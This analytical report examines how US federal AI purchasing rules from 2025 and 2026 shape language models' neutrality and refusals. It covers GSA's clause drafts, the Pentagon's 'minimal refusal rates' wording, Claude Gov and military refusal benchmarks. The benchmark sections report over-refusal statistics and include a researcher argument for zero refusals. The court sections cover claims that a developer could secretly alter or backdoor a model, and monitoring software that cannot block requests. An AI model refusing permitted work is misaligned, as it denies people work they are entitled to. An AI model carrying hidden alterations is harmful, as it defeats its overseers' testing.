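The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to put terms on both principles into every new LLM contract. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing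 policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

For every LLM, an agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to send feedback about answers that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers, so a vendor can usually meet the minimum without touching its model.

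An agency may ask the vendor for more information if its planned use calls for it, for example if the public will talk to the model. It can request an account of the training steps that affect factual accuracy, the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask what training took place outside the United States and what the vendor changed to comply with any other government's rules. As worded, that includes American states as well as foreign countries. A reseller may have to list the prompts, filters and fine-tuning it added to someone else's model.

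These enhanced disclosures could reveal a political instruction in a system prompt, or a model altered to suit the Chinese government. But a vendor can describe its training accurately without changing it. Vought also advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, and without the weights it is harder for agencies to tell whether a slant comes from the model's training or from the vendor's software.

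Agencies should state that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. According to the law firm Baker Botts, that wording could expose vendors to the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and a penalty for each non-compliant invoice. The risk of false claims mainly gives vendors a reason to check what they have certified, and they could reduce that risk by promising less.

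The memo does not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military operations, though it encourages agencies to follow it there. It also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. For models under a free, open-source licence, agencies need only set up their own checks. The memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

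Because the memo is short-lived, a sensible vendor has reason to write a system prompt for federal users rather than retrain its main model. Retraining to suit the current definition of neutrality would change the product for all customers, and the vendor might have to retrain again under the next president. A system prompt would cost much less and be easy to withdraw.

### Two departments write their own terms

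The Department of Energy went further than the memo. The contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, covers purchases in which AI is a predominant part. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. This duty concerns how the model behaves, so a contractor could violate it through an unintended slant.

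Contractors must test for this kind of bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. The examiner makes the same request from two political sides, such as a case for and a case against stricter gun laws, and compares the answers. The contractor must confirm at least once a year that the system still complies. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense, by means that include "model or configuration adjustments". For repeated factual errors, the clause lists "additional training or tuning" among the possible remedies. If the contractor does not fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation.

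This clause is one of the few American purchasing texts that mention retraining as a remedy. The contractor may choose a configuration change instead, and many contractors could do nothing else because they resell a model that another company trained. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level, but a small reseller has little power to make OpenAI or Google retrain a model. The department left out its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national laboratories, because the policy is difficult to apply to research. Further guidance on those contracts is to follow.

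The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for updating purchasing policies. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) reported that compliance is mandatory but that the military services may adapt the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. Two of the guidance's three templates are mainly about documents. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose which disclosures to request, and the second lists the documents bidders are to provide. The third supplies contract language. Because national security systems are exempt, the terms may not reach some of the Pentagon's most sensitive uses.

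### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use to buy commercial products, so one clause in those contracts can affect a large part of the federal market. In 2026, the GSA published three versions of clause 552.239-7001, with very different requirements for models.

#### March: any lawful purpose

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract, and required that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Baker Botts connected the draft to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a similar demand. That dispute had reached a crisis the same week.

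This draft was the most demanding version of the clause, but its next sentence limited the ban on refusals. GSA wrote that vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. Baker Botts concluded that the ban was aimed at system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on use. For example, if an agency had asked Tern to rank citizens by how likely they were to join a protest and a filter had blocked the request, the developer would have had to remove the filter for that agency. The developer could have left the refusal in place if Tern had learned it in training.

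The ban also conflicted with the draft's duty to be truthful. Baker Botts pointed out that developers train or instruct some models to refuse questions on certain subjects because the models answer them unreliably. Removing such a refusal could produce confident errors.

The March draft required vendors to make only "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles. It repeated the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily discover. GSA could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose. The draft also asked vendors to document other known biases, including those from advertising, endorsements and commercial interests.

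#### June: a stricter duty on bias

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, after protests from industry. The new draft removed both the broad licence and the ban on refusals, and limited the government's use of a model to the purposes of each contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

The June draft made the duty on bias stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, so making commercial efforts was no longer enough. GSA dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and prohibited manipulation in favour of any ideological dogma. It also listed ways a developer might introduce such content, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model uses when answering. Because training data and fine-tuning shape a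 model's weights, this draft addressed training more than any other version.

GSA also gave contractors more protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that a contractor would have to pay removal costs only if it failed to fix a violation after specific written notice. The government would have to disclose enough about its finding for the contractor to understand and correct the problem. Contractors would not have to hand over model weights or trade secrets.

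#### What industry objected to

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told GSA that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" were not clear enough to turn into reliable technical measures. It saw a contradiction between the duty to detect and reduce bias and a neutrality principle that seemed to discourage filtering. It objected to secret tests, arguing that companies cannot design a product for a standard they have not seen, and asked GSA to rely on published benchmarks instead. It also wanted the duty reduced to commercially reasonable efforts and the liability for removal costs deleted.

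Other objections concerned which companies the rule would hold responsible. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members could not generally guarantee the neutrality of models they only operate. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for them and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried that the duties would fall on publishers of open models that have no contract with the government and never see its data. Some companies warned that they might seek federal business outside GSA's contracts.

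These comments are lobbying, and companies have an interest in describing any duty as impossible to meet. But the point about control is hard to dispute, because a reseller's promise of neutrality does not by itself bind the developer that trains the model.

#### October: what survived

GSA released the final text at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. This duty still includes training, but it now covers only the first principle, truth-seeking.

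| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Commercial efforts to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both principles | Reasonable efforts toward factual, objective answers |
| Ideological content | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | No manipulation in favour of dogma, with a list of methods | Ban on embedding ideological judgments removed |
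| Government tests | Own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Own benchmarks, disclosed if the government acts on the result | Right to run automated tests kept |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

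The final clause still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and still requires contractors to provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that substantially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. GSA issued the text as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before completing formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again.

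Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She added that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). But GSA could not repeal the executive order, so other agencies still have to include terms on both principles in their LLM contracts. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore need to add its own terms.

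Over seven months, GSA dropped the ban on refusals and then the strict duty of neutrality. Vendors' influence on the contract is easier to see than its effect on their models. However, developers may have already adjusted their models in response to the order, regardless of what the final clause required.

### Have models become more even-handed?

In a study released in May 2025, shortly before the order, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans which way 24 models' answers to 30 political questions leaned. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans saw more of it. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents judged the answers more neutral.

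This method measures how answers look to readers, which is what a politician or a customer would notice. It cannot show whether an answer is wrong, and an accurate answer may look slanted if the evidence favours one party's position. The effect of the neutrality instruction suggests that a vendor could partly satisfy a federal buyer through a system prompt.

OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. OpenAI then used one of its models to grade answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers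 in real use showed signs of political bias, partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test that gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and engaged.

| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
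| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The gaps between the first four models are too small to mean much, especially since one of them was the judge. Equal treatment is also narrower than neutrality. A model that wrote equally good essays on both sides of the abortion debate would pass, even if it consistently favored one side when asked for a recommendation. The companies have since replaced the models tested, so these scores cannot show how the models on sale after the final GSA clause behave.

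The three studies used different questions and different judges, so no one can compare their scores to see whether slant fell after July 2025. OpenAI's comparison does use one test for older and newer models, but the order can't explain most of the 30% improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, fifteen days after Trump signed the order, so it must have done nearly all the training before the order.

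### Rival explanations

Developers had announced similar aims before the order. OpenAI's first Model Spec, in May 2024, told models to take an objective point of view and not to try to change anyone's mind. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

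These dates suggest that the order itself was not the cause, but political pressure may still have played a part. Trump had signed an earlier order in January 2025 calling for AI free of ideological bias, so companies could see what the new administration wanted. Meta's announcement could have been a response to that, but OpenAI's 2024 document could not have been, because Trump was not yet in office.

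The need to keep ordinary users is another plausible cause. A company that sells subscriptions to people of every political opinion loses customers if half of them think its model is biased against them. Westwood and colleagues found that Republicans were modestly more interested in using a model after it had answered neutrally. This incentive would exist without federal contracts, and it involves far more customers.

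OpenAI's later rules do not appear to have changed sharply either. Mowshowitz found the October 2025 and October 2026 versions of its Model Spec similar, although OMB's memo and all three GSA texts appeared between them. But he was assessing the whole document rather than its treatment of politics, and a company can change its training examples without rewriting its published rules.

The order's details suggest a way to separate these causes. The order singles out ideas such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism", while ordinary users also care about taxes, guns and immigration. If the order changed training, models' answers should have changed most on the subjects it names. The change should also be larger among developers that sell to federal agencies, and it should remain when researchers run the models without a system prompt. Researchers could use Buyl and colleagues'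 late-2024 ratings of public figures as a baseline and ask newer models about the same people.

A developer might also give federal customers a separate version of its model. If that version differed from the public one only in its system prompt, the order would have changed the product but not the values trained into the model. A separately trained federal model would be stronger evidence of the government's influence, but that influence would reach only that model's users.

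### Whether the government is asking for neutrality

The administration presents the order as a buyer's decision about quality. The order's opening section says that although the government should hesitate to regulate what private models do, it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. It gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

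The first two are faults on almost any view of what a model is for. A historian who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers wants one that resembles them, and a rule that treats racial groups differently is not even-handed. An agency that uses a model to answer the public's questions also has good reason to want one that both Democrats and Republicans trust. The principles are worded generally, so they would forbid a conservative slant as much as a liberal one.

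Critics reply that the order does not treat the two sides alike. It names only one body of thought as dogma, and all three of its examples come from the same side. Its definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race and sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which psychologists and sociologists study. A model asked why Black families in American cities owned fewer homes in 1960 could hardly answer accurately without describing how lenders and federal housing officials excluded them. Truth-seeking would require the model to include that history, but a suspicious official could object if it called the exclusion systemic racism, as many scholars do.

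Deciding whether a concept is ideology or a finding requires a judgment about what is true and important. Developers have to make such judgments constantly. Critics object that the order presents the government's own judgment as if no judgment were involved.

Later texts partly address this complaint. OMB's memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and GSA removed them in June. But the general wording leaves officials to decide what counts as ideological. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined three other groups in calling the principles ill-defined and asking GSA to remove them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of those groups, supports testing models for bias. She objected to the remaining phrase about unsolicited ideological content because it "could mean very different things to different people", Will reports. Quinn Anex-Ries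 of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the final clause to pressure a vendor, though less freely than under the drafts.

Baker Botts described how state law could conflict with federal purchasing rules. Colorado's AI law requires businesses that use certain systems to avoid discriminating against protected groups, and companies test for demographic bias partly for that reason. An administration hostile to DEI might treat the same tests as ideological content. A vendor facing both demands could drop the tests, keep separate versions of its system, or stop selling to the federal government.

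Prompt-pair tests are a more defensible standard because officials of either party could apply them without first deciding which ideas are dogma. But they work only where equal treatment is appropriate. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they do not, a truthful model should give unequal answers. So someone has to decide which questions belong in the test, and the final GSA clause allows the government to choose them.

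## Military contracts and models that refuse less

Soldiers and intelligence analysts ask about bombs, targets and surveillance, subjects that developers train their public models to treat with caution. Armed forces therefore have more reason than civilian agencies to want fewer refusals. Whether their money affects the values trained into a model depends on which part of the product the developer changes for them.

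Suppose an air force analyst asks Tern, a hypothetical chat model, to rank enemy bridges for an air strike. Even if the usage policy in the contract permits the request, Tern may refuse because of how it was trained. The developer could train a separate version for the air force, but Tern's values would change for everyone only if the developer retrained the public version.

### The July 2025 contracts

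On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps, for national security missions. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

In 2026, the news site The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies briefings on missions and threats, along with "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" (test sets based on military work). One purpose is to inform how the companies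 develop and release their technology. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Test data from a customer could lead a developer to train the customer's aims into a model. A developer that receives several hundred questions from intelligence analysts can see which ones its model refuses, add similar examples to the next round of fine-tuning, and test again. The customer would not have to ask for fewer refusals, because each refusal would count as a failed question. But the papers do not show that any company trained a model on the Pentagon's data, and "refinement" could also mean better system prompts or software. The published wording also does not specify whether the refined models would be public or special versions.

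The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Later amendments added more items for the companies to deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

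One of the released papers, an amended version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the work OpenAI would do. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the document defines these as models built for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates". The document does not describe the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

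OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, in which the company agreed to the contents of an expanded version P00003. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the refusal clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no definite date.

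OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. Neither supplied the final text, and neither appears to have released it by early December 2026.

On 27 February, OpenAI signed another version covering the military's classified networks. It has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted everything under it. The heading suggests that OpenAI still had work to do on models for national security. Without the redacted text, outsiders cannot tell how those models differ from the public ones.

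The denials are plausible, since a records office can release the wrong draft. But the lawyer's first answer contradicts them, and the Pentagon's statement covers only one phrase, so the contract could still require the same thing in other words. The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles as training data, which is a reason to read its interpretation with care. But OpenAI does not dispute that the Pentagon proposed the clause.

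If the denials are true, the Pentagon asked for a change in the model's behaviour and OpenAI declined. The draft would then be good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, and the outcome would count against the idea that a large customer gets whatever it asks for. Neither would show how the delivered models behave. A supplier might reject the clause because missing a vague target could breach the contract, and still train a version that refused fewer lawful requests. If the denials are false, OpenAI promised a model that refused less, but only tests could show whether it delivered one.

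### Claude Gov

Anthropic built separate models for this market, called Claude Gov. When it announced them in June 2025, it said that they refuse less when working with classified information. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes in detail how the models differ from the commercial product.

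| Part of the product | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General model, which refused some prompts from a federal health agency | Dedicated models, described by Anthropic as refusing less on classified material |
| Monitoring software | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
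| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

By January 2026, Anthropic's military usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The remaining limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

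The health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used the commercial model in 2025. The CDC's normal work includes questions about dangerous diseases, which a public model may treat as suspicious. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, although the California court does not explain how. The incident shows why a government customer might pay for a separate version.

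The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it for use, and Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback. Nobody can adjust the model afterwards as they would ordinary software, so if the Pentagon objects to a refusal trained into its weights, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.

Claude Gov is the clearest case of government demand leading a developer to offer a model with different refusals. How much the refusals differ is unknown, because Anthropic describes them only in general terms and no outside tester appears to have published refusal rates for the model.

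### Anthropic's refusal and the supply chain designation

The dispute began over Anthropic's usage policy. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

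On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* extended the demand to every contract for AI services, instructing officials to include an "any lawful use" provision. The instruction concerned usage policies rather than refusals trained into the models.

Amodei's case was partly technical. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Michael thought Anthropic wanted a role in approving military operations. He later said that at a December meeting, the company's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

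On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

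Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March. A day later, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions in 2026 revenue. It kept its two limits anyway, which is strong evidence that a developer can keep a rule when an important customer objects. But the Pentagon had already persuaded it to give up most of its other restrictions.

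#### From contract terms to the model's design

In court, the government shifted its argument from Anthropic's usage policy to the model itself. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" and said that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned the claim about live interference because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It argued instead that the danger was the developer's power to decide a model's values, since Anthropic might secretly change a future version before it was installed to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

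The California court rejected the argument. It found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the supply chain statute. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

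A second case, over a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, had the opposite outcome. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

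On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, one court has struck down the first designation, while the second remains in force.

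If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it could affect how suppliers train their models. A company might train a model to be careful about targeting because the model makes mistakes, and the Pentagon might see the resulting refusals as manipulation of the model's design. The safest course for a supplier would be to train its models to refuse less. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. There is no public evidence yet that a developer has changed its training for this reason.

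### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published some of the terms the next day. The agreement, described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. On 2 March, it added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

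OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It runs the models only in the cloud and keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check whether users cross the red lines. It says other AI companies have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov partly supports this claim, since Claude Gov's monitoring software cannot block anything.

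The two companies therefore put their limits in different places. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid two uses that it could not technically prevent. OpenAI accepted a contract that permits all lawful uses, but the company says its models and filters can still decline requests. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, describing the Pentagon's position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want". By her account, the Pentagon's only condition was that OpenAI not use its usage policy to govern military operations.

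Mulligan also wrote that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", which is hard to reconcile with Evans's later statement that the Pentagon had proposed the clause on minimal refusal rates. Both statements could be true if Mulligan meant only the talks about classified networks and the clause came from earlier talks about the prototype contract. Otherwise, the Pentagon was more interested in the model's behaviour than Mulligan suggested.

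OpenAI could also keep its promise while supplying a military version that refuses less than the public model. For example, a developer could give a model full safety training and teach it to answer questions about enemy missiles while still refusing to help make nerve gas.

*All Lawful Use* disputes some of the other protections. OpenAI says that running its models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. The post argues that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. It also questions whether the contract fixes the law as it stood at signing, because the first clause refers only to "all lawful purposes". Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, though his company had just lost the work to OpenAI. The contract's "System Oversight" section might settle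 some of this, but The Intercept received it fully redacted.

### Refusal rates on military questions

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often 31 public models and three military ones refuse military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that a soldier might legitimately ask but a model might treat as unsafe. Another model sorted the replies into answers, refusals, evasions and other failures.

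| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |

EdgeRunner AI tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for military tasks, but the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, refused about as often as the original. Training a model for military work does not necessarily change what it refuses, so a military customer may have to pay for that change separately.

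Some failures came from outside the model's weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank replies to 12.8% of the questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters that a developer could remove fairly easily for a military customer.

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. They keep the veterans' questions private, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the questions were as legitimate as the researchers say. They chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so GPT-5.2 would presumably refuse far less than 95.2% of a soldier's everyday requests.

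A second test shows how much refusal rates depend on the questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. One question asks when a commander may attack a target if civilians are likely to die. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. GPT-5 Mini averaged 94.3% correct answers across the test's categories but refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions.

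Johns and colleagues removed violent content from their questions, and answering a multiple-choice question about a rule provides less practical help than answering a request from a soldier in the field. The contrast suggests that public models readily explain the rules of war but often refuse to help fight a war.

### Whether fewer refusals mean fewer safeguards

Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase probably means a model with "little or no safeguards". A refusal can be the last obstacle to an unlawful request, especially if the contract permits anything the government considers lawful and the monitoring software cannot intervene. Khlaaf also objects to private firms deciding matters of war that are the state's responsibility, so she is not simply defending the companies' limits.

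FitzGerald and colleagues reply that refusing a legitimate request is a defect. Military work is inherently violent, and soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. Refusing to tell a bomb disposal technician how a device is triggered protects nobody and may get the technician killed. Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals matter when they concern the treatment of detainees or the decision to open fire, because soldiers lose the model's help with the rules when the stakes are high.

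The two sides are mostly talking about different requests. A single refusal rate counts refusing the technician's question the same as refusing to help hide the killing of prisoners, so a contract that specifies only a low rate gives the developer a reason to reduce both kinds of refusal. China's standard has political aims, but it avoids this problem by testing questions a model should refuse separately from questions it should answer. A military contract could likewise test lawful requests separately from clearly illegal orders, but the published definition of "Mission Models" does not distinguish between them.

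FitzGerald and colleagues go further and argue for zero refusals in closed military models. This position is easier to defend if other people and systems reliably stop unlawful requests. The veterans' questions cannot test whether that happens, because every question is supposed to be legitimate.

### Looking for effects on public models

Military money could affect public models too. A developer might find it cheaper to maintain one model than two, and so relax refusals for military and public users alike. It might also use a military model to generate training examples for its public one. Liu and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest that preferences can pass between models in this way. The test sets that the Pentagon shares could influence any model the developer is working on.

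The published refusal rates show no clear sign that the contracts made public models more willing to help soldiers. OpenAI's rate rose from 87.3% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025 before the July contracts, to 95.2% for GPT-5.2, released in December. Google's rate fell slightly, from 56.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions without its reasoning mode and 83.3% with it, so a comparison with Grok 4 depends on the setting. DeepSeek R1, whose Chinese developer has no contract with the Pentagon, had the lowest refusal rate of all the public models.

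Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so other changes could have hidden a small effect in these figures. The figures come from a paper published in March 2026 and do not cover models that the companies trained after that year's agreements. A better test would put the same questions to public models released since then, and compare developers with military contracts to those without.

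Public usage policies have changed more visibly. The Intercept recounts that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 and that Google reversed its ban on weapons and surveillance uses the following year. OpenAI made its change more than a year before the July contracts, so those payments cannot have caused it, though the company may have been hoping for military work. Despite the new policy, the consumer version of ChatGPT still refused when The Intercept asked it in 2026 to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

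## Advertising and training for engagement

Advertisers pay for space near a model's answers, which they can get without changing how the model responds. The Pentagon, by contrast, had reason to want such changes. Advertising affects the values trained into a model only if the revenue, or the user attention that generates it, influences training.

### Where the advertisements appear

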